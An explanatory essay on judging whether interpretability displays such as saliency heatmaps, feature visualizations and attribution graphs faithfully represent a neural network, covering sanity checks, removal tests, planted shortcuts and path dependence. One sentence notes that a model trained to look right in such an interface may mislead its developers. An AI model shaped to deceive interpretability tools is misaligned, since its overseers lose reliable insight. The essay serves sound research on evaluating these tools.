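# Judging whether a visual interpretability interface can be trusted, and building that judgement into the interface

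## What interpretability interfaces show and what it means to trust them

An interpretability interface is a visual tool that shows what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Depending on the tool, a user sees coloured patches over a photograph, a row of small synthetic images, a list of verbal labels, or a graph with arrows. People use these displays to look for the reasons for a model's decision, find biases, and predict how the model will behave on untested inputs. All of these uses assume that the display represents the network accurately, but an inaccurate display can still look convincing.

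A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, organized in layers. Its millions of numerical settings are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Anyone with access can read these settings, but they come with no explanation of what they do, which is why interpretability tools are needed.

Many of today's displays build on ideas brought together in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), an article in the online journal Distill. Its working interfaces combine techniques that researchers had until then mostly studied separately. A section near the end, "How Trustworthy Are These Interfaces?", sets out two doubts about the whole approach, gives partial answers, and calls for further research.

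### The "floppy ear" interface

The article's running example is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. GoogLeNet, an image classifier that scores every image against 1,000 classes, labels the photograph "Labrador retriever", and the interface is meant to show why.

At each hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), GoogLeNet applies the same set of detectors, also called channels, at every position in the image. This produces a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two axes for position and one for the channel. Each number is an activation, which measures how strongly one detector responded at one position. A layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of activations, and a raw printout of them is nearly useless. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a Google Research post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, gave "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an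 example of what one would learn from it.

To make the numbers readable, the interface treats parts of the network as features. A feature is a neuron, a channel or a direction in the activations (a fixed mixture of channels) that the analyst takes as one unit of meaning. Each feature gets a picture of what it responds to, made by feature visualization (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017, *Feature Visualization*). A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to increase the feature's activation. Real photographs could be used instead, but nearly every photograph of a dog's ear also contains a dog's head, and it's hard to tell which of the two the channel responds to. One of the optimized pictures for GoogLeNet looks like a drooping ear, which is why the feature is called the "floppy ear" detector.

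Olah and colleagues preferred pictures to words because words can omit differences between detectors. For example, GoogLeNet has several detectors that could all be labelled "floppy ear", but they appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them.

A picture of a feature doesn't reveal whether the feature had any influence on the answer. For that the interface uses attribution, a number for how much one part of the input or of the network contributed to an output. The 2018 article computes it with a simple formula:

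attribution of feature *i* to class *c* = *aᵢ* × ∂*y*꜀/∂*aᵢ*

Here *aᵢ* is the activation of the feature, *y*꜀ is the score of the class, and the fraction is the rate at which the score rises as the activation rises. In a made-up example, if the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 and the "Labrador retriever" score rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of activation, the attribution is 2. The formula assumes that the rate at the network's current state stays the same all the way down to an activation of zero. If the rate changes along the way, the attribution is an estimate and may be a poor one.

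The most common way to show attributions is a heatmap, or saliency map, which draws them as colour over the input. Olah and colleagues objected that the meaning of a single pixel depends on its neighbours and is lost when brightness or contrast changes, and that an ordinary heatmap covers only one class at a time. They therefore moved attribution to the hidden layers, where it measures whether a feature such as a floppy ear mattered at a given position, rather than whether the colour of a pixel did. When a user hovers over a channel, the interface shows where in the photograph that channel responded and which classes it supports.

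Some of what the user sees comes from design choices. Tens of thousands of neurons are too many to look at, so "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" merges them into a handful of groups using matrix factorization, which breaks a large table of numbers into a few recurring patterns. The designer decides whether the groups should best preserve what the network detected, what would change its behaviour, or what caused the present output, and any grouping loses information. The article also alters the gradients (the slopes in the formula) for its heatmaps over positions, because GoogLeNet's own gradients are noisy and produce checkerboard patterns. This makes the pictures cleaner than the computation they depict. The article discloses the change, but a user looking only at the picture wouldn't know about it.

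Later tools follow the same plan with different units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active features drawn from a large dictionary. An attribution graph, which the AI company Anthropic presented in 2025, shows the features active on one input and their estimated effects on each other and on the output. The graph is meant to follow "the chain of intermediate steps" from prompt to response (Anthropic's paper, quoted in Willison, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*).

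### The doubts its authors raised

Features are open to doubt because a neuron may not represent roughly the same thing in every image, and its picture may not show accurately what it represents. If a channel responds to ears in one photograph and to something unrelated in the next, an ear icon will mislead the user about the second photograph, however good the attribution is.

Olah and colleagues based their answer partly on earlier research, which had found meaningful directions in other networks. In the best-known case, subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen". They also drew on their own study of GoogLeNet, in which they had checked neurons in three ways. They optimized pictures without using a learned model of natural images, so that whatever appeared in a picture was there because it made the neuron fire. They looked at the whole range of examples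 that activate a neuron. And they generated deliberately varied pictures for the same neuron, to see whether one meaning covered them all. Many neurons seemed to correspond to sensible ideas, but many others had no clean meaning, including "poly-semantic" neurons that respond to a mixture such as cats and cars. For these they suggested showing several pictures per neuron, or choosing directions that separate the meanings better. They added that people can find it useful to think of a feature as a detector even if it isn't a flawless one.

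That is a reasonable answer for GoogLeNet, but success there is weak evidence about other networks. The researchers chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they didn't know why. Even within GoogLeNet, a user who sees a single icon can't tell whether it represents a clean channel.

They found attribution harder. They wrote that no method was clearly right and that there was reason to think all the existing ones were slightly wrong. A network's output can depend on inputs acting together, and the credit each input receives may then depend on the path used to calculate it, which they call path dependence. The mapping between neighbouring layers is essentially linear, and they considered attribution there to be well founded. The formula above supports this, because when a score is a weighted sum of activations, activation times slope equals each feature's term in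 the sum. For layers further apart, they reported that, in their experience, attribution between high-level features and the output was much more consistent than attribution to the input.

The argument about neighbouring layers is mathematical, but the claim about distant layers is an impression published without measurements. Consistency also doesn't establish correctness, since a method can return the same wrong number every time. The heatmap over pixels, which attributes an output all the way back to the input, is the least reliable display by the paper's own account, and the paper describes it as the most common interface.

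Olah and colleagues then proposed a standard for the interface as a whole, that the information it displays should not lead users to wrong conclusions about the model. They found the same principle in Mackinlay's work on data graphics, and admitted that their own interfaces had room to improve. An interface can fail this standard even if every icon in it is accurate. By their estimate, it would take hours to audit the long tail of channels that each slightly affect the output, so a practical interface shows only the few with the largest effects, and users may wrongly conclude that those few determined the output. They also warned, in passing, that developers who train a model to look right in such an interface may end up with a model that misleads them.

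### Three questions inside the word "trust"

"Can this interface be trusted?" runs together three questions that have separate answers:

1. Is the display faithful, that is, does it match what the model computes?
2. Does the reader draw the right conclusion from it?
3. Is the model's decision right?

An interface can accurately explain a wrong answer. Olah and Satyanarayan mention that detecting a floppy ear raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a beagle and the network answers "Labrador retriever". The interface highlights the ear, shows the floppy-ear icon, and reports that this channel responded to the ear and raised the "Labrador retriever" score. All of this is true, but that part of the display gives no sign of the error, because the ear would look the same if the label were correct.

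A user can draw a bad conclusion from a faithful display, for example by thinking "it found a real dog's ear, so it has probably got the breed right". If they instead check which classes the channel supports and find both breeds there, they will conclude that the ear doesn't distinguish between the two and look for other evidence.

The opposite can also happen. A heatmap might highlight the dog while the network's score depends on the grass behind it. If the network correctly labels the dog a Labrador, the display looks sensible, but the user now wrongly believes that the network relied on the dog. They may not find out until the network fails to recognize a Labrador photographed on a carpet. Researchers use "plausibility" to mean how reasonable a display looks to a person. Users can judge plausibility at a glance, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

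Much writing on explainable AI overlooks these differences by treating more trust as the goal. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field and finds that many studies assume, openly or tacitly, that explanations raise trust, although the experimental results are mixed. It points out that an explanation can be useful either by supporting a correct output or by exposing a wrong one. The paper that introduced LIME, an early and widely used explanation method, gives an example of the second use, in which an explanation revealed a wrong causal relation behind a model's decision. A good display ought to lower the user's trust in such a case, but a developer who counts rising trust as success will record this as a failure.

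A model can also deserve trust on the third question in more than one way. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model for a two-way classification that is right only 50% of the time, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals. Suppose such a model scores loan applicants and is right for 90% of one half of them and 10% of the other half. A loan officer who knows which half is which can accept the scores in the first group and reverse them in the second, and will be right 90% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is trust that the patterns separating its right answers from its wrong ones are available to the user. They add in a footnote that well-calibrated probabilities from the model can have the same effect. Any display should therefore be compared with the model's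 confidence, which is its own score for how sure it is. If that score already flags the wrong decisions, a display has to do better to be worth including.

### How people come to trust, and when they have reason to

Trustworthiness is how far a model or display deserves reliance for a stated purpose, whereas trust is a person's willingness to rely on it. People who trust a model or display more than it deserves accept wrong outputs, which is called over-reliance, and people who trust it too little ignore outputs that would have helped.

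Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, offer the most detailed account of how people judge whether a system is trustworthy. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but it draws on psychological models of how people judge one another's character. It distinguishes actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness is the degree to which a system meets a particular person's standards for a particular task at a particular time, so the same accuracy can be enough for one person and too low for another. Someone who asks only that the system do better than they would alone may accept 85% accuracy as a novice but require 95% as an expert. A skin-cancer classifier that is right in 95% of cases on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets a 90% standard only for patients with light skin.

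People cannot observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so they estimate it from cues. This estimate is its perceived trustworthiness. A cue may be an accuracy figure, a company logo, the look of the interface, how long an answer takes, or an explanation. An interpretability display is one cue among many on the same screen. The estimate will be accurate only if the cues are relevant and available, and people detect and use them.

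A cue is relevant to the extent that it tracks actual trustworthiness. Results on the task itself are a good guide to trustworthiness, while a brand's popularity is a poor one. A human-like manner may not track it at all, because a designer can give one to any system, good or bad. Relevance also depends on what the user wants to know. In the beagle example, the floppy-ear icon is good evidence that the network responded to the puppy but poor evidence about the breed.

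A relevant cue must also be available. Users could learn a great deal from the quality of the training data, but they often have no access to it. The degree of path dependence in each attribution is another relevant cue. The 2018 paper suggested that interfaces could show it, but the paper's own interface didn't.

Then the user has to notice the cue. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of information about training data that is available but goes undetected because it sits behind an inconspicuous link. The floppy-ear interface has a similar weakness, since its list of the classes a channel supports updates only when the user hovers over that channel. A user who never does so won't find out that the ear also counts towards "beagle".

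Finally, utilization means interpreting the cue correctly and giving it the right weight, which people often fail to do. Lay users seem to give more weight to a handful of their own experiences with a system than to the results of large-scale testing, and people who know little about a system or its task may take a well-made interface as a sign of accuracy. Because many interpretability tools have very well-made interfaces, this last mistake is a particular hazard for them.

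Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish judging a system from relying on one of its outputs. If the documentation gives an accuracy of 95%, the user still has to decide whether the answer on the screen is one of the 5% that are wrong. A display drawn for that one input might help with this decision, which accuracy figures and certificates can't do, and this is the best reason for having one.

A user's trust in a system may match the system's trustworthiness only by luck. Jacovi and colleagues address this with the idea of warranted trust. On their account, trust always concerns a contract, meaning a specific behaviour the user expects, such as correct predictions or equal treatment of two groups. Trust in that contract is warranted if the model's ability to fulfil it causes the trust. In their example, a user trusts a model because of its polished visual interface. Polished interfaces and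 good models tend to occur together because both take money, but neither produces the other. If someone quietly replaced the model with a worse one, the interface would look as good as before and the user would go on trusting the model. The user's trust was therefore unwarranted even while the model was good.

Warranted trust is stricter than calibrated trust, which only has to match trustworthiness. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) conflates the two, and Jacovi and colleagues note that people sometimes use "calibrated" to mean "warranted". The difference matters to someone choosing an interface, because trust that happens to match the model's trustworthiness today will stop matching after the next update unless something about the model caused that trust.

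Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a model, then damaging the model or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. For a display, this means checking whether users become more wary when the same interface runs on a damaged model.

Jacovi and colleagues also say that looking at a model's reasoning can produce warranted trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning process and that process matches what the user already believes good reasoning on the task looks like. A misleading display prevents the user from meeting the first condition, and a user who has no such beliefs can't meet the second. A person who can't tell a beagle from a Labrador has nothing to compare the floppy-ear evidence with, so a better drawing won't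 help. Such a user has to rely on outside evidence, such as an expert's opinion or the model's record on test cases, and a test record is informative only if the test cases resemble the ones the user will meet.

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, focus on the cues that produce trust, which designers control more directly than trust itself. They regard a trustworthiness cue as warranted if its creator uses it truthfully, without intent to deceive; if it reflects a real attribute of the model (its ability, the intentions behind it, or the soundness of its process); and if it leads the intended users to well-calibrated judgements about that attribute. The last condition is the hardest for interpretability displays to meet because it depends on people as much as software. Liao and Sundar argue that users often don't examine an explanation and instead rely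 on the "explainability heuristic", the assumption that a system that offers explanations must be capable. A user who relies on it becomes more confident in a model because there is a heatmap, whatever the heatmap shows. They expect a cue to work better if its users have the ability and motivation to study it properly, or if it doesn't trigger an unfounded rule of thumb.

To guard against deliberate deception, Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" cues, which take the creator real effort to present, and they rank a user-friendly explanation display as more expensive than an accuracy figure. This is in tension with Jacovi and colleagues' example of a polished interface, where the trust that comes from money spent on the display is unwarranted. The two positions are compatible, because Liao and Sundar ask for relevance and calibration as well as truthfulness. But the cost of a display is evidence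 about the developer's commitment and budget, not about whether the display matches the model.

### The order of the checks

The three questions suggest an order of work, which differs a little from the order in which a user meets them.

Faithfulness comes first, and it is tested by comparing the display with the model, regardless of whether the picture looks sensible. The test depends on what the interface draws, because each kind of display can be wrong in a different way. A heatmap can mark parts of the input that didn't matter, a picture or label can misdescribe what a feature means, and an attribution graph can include internal steps that didn't lead to the output.

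The next step is to test the link between the display and the decision. This requires a set of cases with known answers, including some the model got wrong. Evaluators can then check whether the displays differ between right and wrong decisions in ways that add information beyond the model's confidence. They can do most of this without users, so it makes sense to do it before recruiting any. If the displays for right and wrong answers look alike, as they did for the beagle's ear, even a perfect reader can't use them to tell the answers apart.

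It is worth testing people only after this, by comparing which decisions they accept and reject with and without the display. An unfaithful display might do well in such a study by luck, and a developer who had skipped the earlier steps would not know why it had helped or whether it would keep helping after the next change to the model. A designer needs the same results to add a reliability signal, meaning anything in the interface that indicates how far to rely on the display or the decision. A signal that isn't based on measurements is another cue of unknown relevance.

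## Checking a heatmap

Each patch of colour in a heatmap implies a prediction about the model. If the map attributes much of the "Labrador retriever" score to the puppy's ear, covering the ear should lower that score. There are four common ways to test such predictions, and each can mislead people who don't know its weaknesses.

### Faithfulness as agreement plus validity

Most writers have left the idea of faithfulness informal or defined it through whichever test they happened to run. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a stricter definition. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a particular model, a particular family of interventions (changes that someone might make to the input or to the model's internal state) and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

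1. Agreement: the attribution's scores predict the observed effects of those interventions to within ξ.
2. Validity: the model's training supported interventions of this kind, because the model saw such altered states during training or its developers explicitly prepared it for them.

They write agreement as

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the change in the output score when someone carries out the intervention, and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attributions alone would lead one to expect. Suppose a heatmap credits the ear with 2 points of the "Labrador retriever" score, and covering the ear lowers the score by 1.8. The prediction is off by 0.2, which is fine if the tolerance is 0.5. But if the model never saw a dog with a covered ear in training, some of that 1.8 may be a reaction to the strange patch, and the validity condition fails.

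Madsen and colleagues use the definition to argue that explanations of ordinary models can't guarantee these conditions. They work at Guide Labs, which trains its own language model to meet them. The definition is useful even if one rejects their argument, because it makes faithfulness relative to a purpose. A gradient, for example, measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to a pixel, but a user usually wants to know what would happen if a whole object were missing. A heatmap can be right about small changes and wrong about large ones, so whoever checks it must first decide which changes it should predict.

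### Randomizing the weights

The easiest check requires only a copy of the model with randomized weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map can't help anyone debug a model if it looks the same after the model has lost everything it learned. They drew a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and drew the map again. They repeated this down through the network until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for the image classifier Inception v3. At each step they measured how closely the new map resembled the original.

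The test covered several methods that people still use. A plain gradient map colours each pixel by how fast the class score changes with it. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the rate over a series of images between a baseline, typically all zeros, and the real image, then multiplies by the difference between the two. Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but drops negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive pictures.

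When Adebayo and colleagues changed the network's weights, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed too, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network they destroyed. The guided backpropagation maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that doesn't use a model. An edge detector also outlines the bird in a photograph, and a viewer can easily mistake that outline for an explanation of the model's label, "bird".

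With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still recognizable in the maps after several rounds of randomization, because both methods multiply by the image, which hadn't changed. But the signs of the attributions, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, lost their correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Many interfaces draw only the size of each attribution, so they show what came from the photograph without the signs, which responded to the change in the model.

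In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned no general connection between shapes and labels. The integrated-gradients maps changed, mostly in sign, but an analyst judging them by eye might well have accepted them as legitimate.

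Later work has weakened the test as a way to choose between methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, pointed out that pure noise passes it with excellent marks. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

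where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero, which the test counts as a large change and therefore a success. Gradients in common image networks look a good deal like noise, so part of their good result may come from that.

Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should partly survive when only some layers are randomized. Suppose the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the randomized upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on the lake whatever g is, so a faithful map will leave it blank before and after randomization. They randomized the upper layers of VGG-16 five times and found that the lake and the grass stayed irrelevant, while the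 outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick stayed visible. In a ResNet, whose skip connections carry signals past each layer, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the originals after they randomized a layer, so a map that changed completely would overstate the change in the network.

Users should worry most that tests of heatmaps can conflict. Guided backpropagation failed the randomization test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation was clearly better at finding pixels that affected the output than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

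The result of the randomization test also depends on the images. When a picture has one object in the middle of the frame, a good map looks much like an edge drawing, so the original test could hardly distinguish them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used networks trained on pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so both passed. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the methods it covered responded to randomization as long as they left the gradients unmodified.

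In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the procedure. One variant averages each map over several noisy copies of the input before the comparison, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. Another drops the pairwise comparison and measures how much more complex the map becomes once the whole network is random.

The test is a reasonable screen. If a map stays the same after the trained weights in every layer have been replaced, on images where several things could have determined the label, it is no use for judging the model. A change in the map shows only that the weights had some influence on it. Ranking methods by how much their maps changed would mostly reflect noise.

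### Removing what the map highlights

A removal test comes closer to the definition of faithfulness because it measures agreement directly. The evaluator divides the image into regions, ranks them by attribution, and deletes them in order, typically by blurring or greying them out, recording the model's score after each deletion. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly. The average fall is called the area over the perturbation curve. It means little without a baseline, since deleting almost any part of a photograph changes the score slightly.

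Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a detector for AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews, where a forged picture of a broken product can earn a refund. They wanted a heatmap that a moderator could show to a customer who appeals. They tested each map against three controls that don't use the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre of the frame, and an edge drawing. A method passed if deleting the regions it highlighted changed the detector's score more than deleting random regions did, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero.

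Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps with the random one. Twelve passed on 200 real photographs with a local AI edit, and 8 passed on 60 fully generated images. The centre blob and the edge drawing, which are among the 17, failed on both sets, and the blob did significantly worse than random on generated images. None of the Grad-CAM variants showed an advantage. The best performers were methods that perturb the image, such as occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the drop in score. Their lead should be discounted somewhat, as Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge, because the test and their version of occlusion both delete regions by blurring, which favours occlusion.

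Such a score depends on both the model and the fill used for the deleted regions. The same maps had all failed on an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. Its output was nearly constant, so the maps had little to explain. On that earlier detector, filling the deleted regions with the average colour instead of a blur also reversed the sign of the advantage for a whole family of methods. A published score for integrated gradients is therefore weak evidence of how the method will perform on another model, and an evaluator should repeat the test with at least two kinds of fill.

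A heatmap can score well on location without any connection to the detector, because edited objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph. Checking that the map lands on the right object therefore doesn't replace the earlier tests. Kuturin and colleagues could measure location because they knew which region the editing tool had been told to change. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, their best map scored 0.466 and the centre blob scored 0.462. Occlusion, which did well at moving the detector's score, reached only 0.256.

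The standard objection to removal tests is that the edited image is unlike anything the model saw in training. If a grey square covers an ear in a photograph, the score may fall because of the square rather than because the ear is missing. Blurring the ear instead keeps the image closer to a natural one, but doesn't remove the problem.

Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested heatmaps by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the training and test sets, training a new network on the altered images, and measuring its accuracy. Because the new network had been trained on images with gaps, any loss of accuracy had to come from the lost information rather than from the unfamiliarity of the gaps. By this standard, several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

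Retraining fixes the validity problem, but it tests a new network instead of the one the user relies on. Suppose the original network identified Labradors by their ears, although their muzzles would have worked just as well. A faithful map marks the ears, the evaluator deletes them from every image, and the retrained network learns to use muzzles. Accuracy stays high, so the map fails the test even though it was right about the original network. The procedure measures where the data contains useful information, not which information a particular model uses. It also requires retraining for every method and every amount of deletion. Madsen and colleagues avoid both problems by hiding parts of the input throughout the original training, so that the model treats gaps as normal input. Someone judging a finished model that wasn't trained this way has to use an approximate test.

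Even if a heatmap passes cleanly, the region it highlights may not be evidence about the right answer. Suppose one microphone records a voice and a hum, and another records only the hum. A model that identifies speakers will do best if it subtracts the second recording from the first. Removing the second recording changes the output, so a faithful map has to mark it, although the hum reveals nothing about who is speaking. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, object that maps earn higher removal scores for marking suppressors, which makes these scores a poor guide for anyone looking for shortcuts.

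### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. In a well-known case, a classifier recognized horses by a photographer's copyright tag, which researchers discovered when a heatmap highlighted the tag. To test whether heatmaps reliably reveal shortcuts, an evaluator plants one in the training data, confirms that the model uses it, and checks whether the heatmap shows it. People tend to leave out the control, which is a model whose answers don't depend on the same cue.

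Clark and colleagues supplied the control by making three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark over part of the picture, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half of the images of each animal had the watermark, so it was no help. The third had no watermarks. The network trained on the first set had learned to use the watermark, since its score (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 on images where the watermark was no more common on dogs than on cats.

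The heatmaps barely changed with what the network had learned about the watermark. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. For all five methods, this ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't, whichever network they explained. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had learned from an informative or a useless watermark accounted for 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most attribution in networks that had never seen one in training. An edge filter that uses no model produced a similar pattern, and Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow visual salience, meaning whatever is bright or sharply outlined.

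The horse classifier did depend on the copyright tag, but on this evidence the heatmap might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it.

How damaging this is depends on what the maps are supposed to show. Clark and colleagues expect a map to mark inputs that carry information about the answer, and the maps clearly failed at that. They may still be faithful to the model, because a network trained on useless watermarks may process them in order to subtract them. Watermarks also affected the output of the network that had never seen one, lowering its score from 0.90 to 0.85 on the test set where they favoured dogs. A faithful map could properly show some of that effect. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the attributions, which were the part most sensitive to the model in the 2018 experiments. They used one type of network and the default settings of each method.

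Another of their results is harder to excuse. They repeated the experiment with the colour encoding reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same, and the retrained networks did equally well. Yet for some methods, the watermark now received less attribution than the same area without it. This is probably because these methods multiply by the pixel values or by their distance from zero, and the reversal had moved the bright watermark from the top of the scale to the bottom.

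Unlike an evaluator who plants a shortcut, an ordinary user doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably depended on an artefact and tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know what it was. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also wrongly pointed to artefacts that a model didn't use.

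Some shortcuts have no location that a heatmap could mark. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) mention slight shifts in colour or brightness between medical scanners, which affect every pixel at once. The marketplace detector had the same kind of flaw. Its first version scored a nearly perfect 0.9999 on held-out images because the real photographs were in one file format and the AI-generated images in another. Kuturin and colleagues discovered this without a heatmap, by converting the generated images to the format of the real ones, which lowered the score to 0.7254.

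Pooling many heatmaps can reveal unsuspected shortcuts. The program SpRAy groups a model's heatmaps into clusters, and a small, unusual cluster may point to a separate strategy. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images break the pattern. Those few images are the ones that would reveal a strong shortcut. Pahde and colleagues had more success with a longer procedure, in which software picks out unusual explanations and internal features, and medical experts decide which are artefacts. The software then models each artefact from the network's activations and ranks other images by how strongly they show it, so that the experts can correct the labels and repeat the process. Pahde and colleagues used this procedure to find artefacts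 such as band-aids in photographs of skin lesions and reduce their effect.

In such a procedure, the evaluator uses the heatmap to find marks the model may be relying on. To confirm that it relies on a mark, the evaluator should add the mark to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and see whether the model's answers change.

### Comparing several methods

The last check, which takes very little effort, is to run several attribution methods on the same input and see whether they highlight the same things. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many methods are closely related. Adebayo and colleagues note that for a common kind of network, and under mild conditions, DeepLift and ε-LRP reduce to gradient times input. In that case, agreement among the three methods is no more evidence than the result of one.

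Disagreement is more informative. A model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁·x₂, shows where it comes from. The model could represent a detector that responds only when it finds an ear and a muzzle together. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and the question is how much of that output to attribute to each input.

The slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁. At (1,1) both slopes are 1, so gradient times input gives each input a credit of 1. The credits add up to 2, which is twice the output.

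Path methods avoid this by starting from a baseline that stands for "nothing there", moving to the actual input, and adding up the credit along the way. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line. On the line from (0,0), both inputs equal α, where α runs from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is therefore also α, and its average over the line is ½. Each input gets ½, which adds up to the output's total change of 1. Other paths can divide the credit differently. If x₁ goes from 0 to 1 first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0, so x₁ gets no credit. When x₂ then goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x₂ gets all the credit.

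| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Straight path from (0,0) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| x₁ first, from (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ first, from (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight path from (−1,−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the path dependence that Olah and colleagues warned about in 2018. Nothing about the model determines how to split the joint effect, so any split is a convention. SHAP, another popular method, uses a fair one, averaging over all the orders in which the inputs could be added, which here gives ½ and ½ again. When a score is only a weighted sum of the inputs, every path from a given baseline gives the same answer, so large differences between paths are a sign that inputs interact.

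The last row of the table shows the effect of the baseline. The output at (−1,−1) is also 1, so there is no difference in output to explain, and both inputs get zero. A black baseline has a similar effect in a photograph. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between a pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel always gets zero, even if the model recognized the animal by its black nose. An interface that shows such a map should state the baseline, because the colours are relative to it and the user can't infer it from the picture.

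The example also shows why a claim of faithfulness must state which interventions it covers. The output falls by 1 whether x₁, x₂ or both are set to 0. Gradient times input is correct for the single deletions but predicts a fall of 2 for the double one. The straight path from (0,0) predicts the double deletion correctly but is off by ½ on each single one. No pair of credits can predict all three results correctly if the reader simply adds them. When two maps disagree, one may be broken, or each may be correct for a different question. A removal test that matches the user's question will show which map to use.

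Retraining can also make heatmaps disagree. Madsen and colleagues point out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradictory attributions for the same input because they learned different ways to solve the task. An evaluator who compares maps before and after retraining should expect some change even if the method is sound, and needs to repeat the other checks on the new model.

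### What no attribution method can promise

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that part of the difficulty is permanent. Its main result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which their developers present as advantages. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, an assumption that neural networks easily satisfy.

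Under these assumptions, a user who sees only the attributions can do no better in the worst case than random guessing on certain questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. More exactly, for any rule the user adopts, the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

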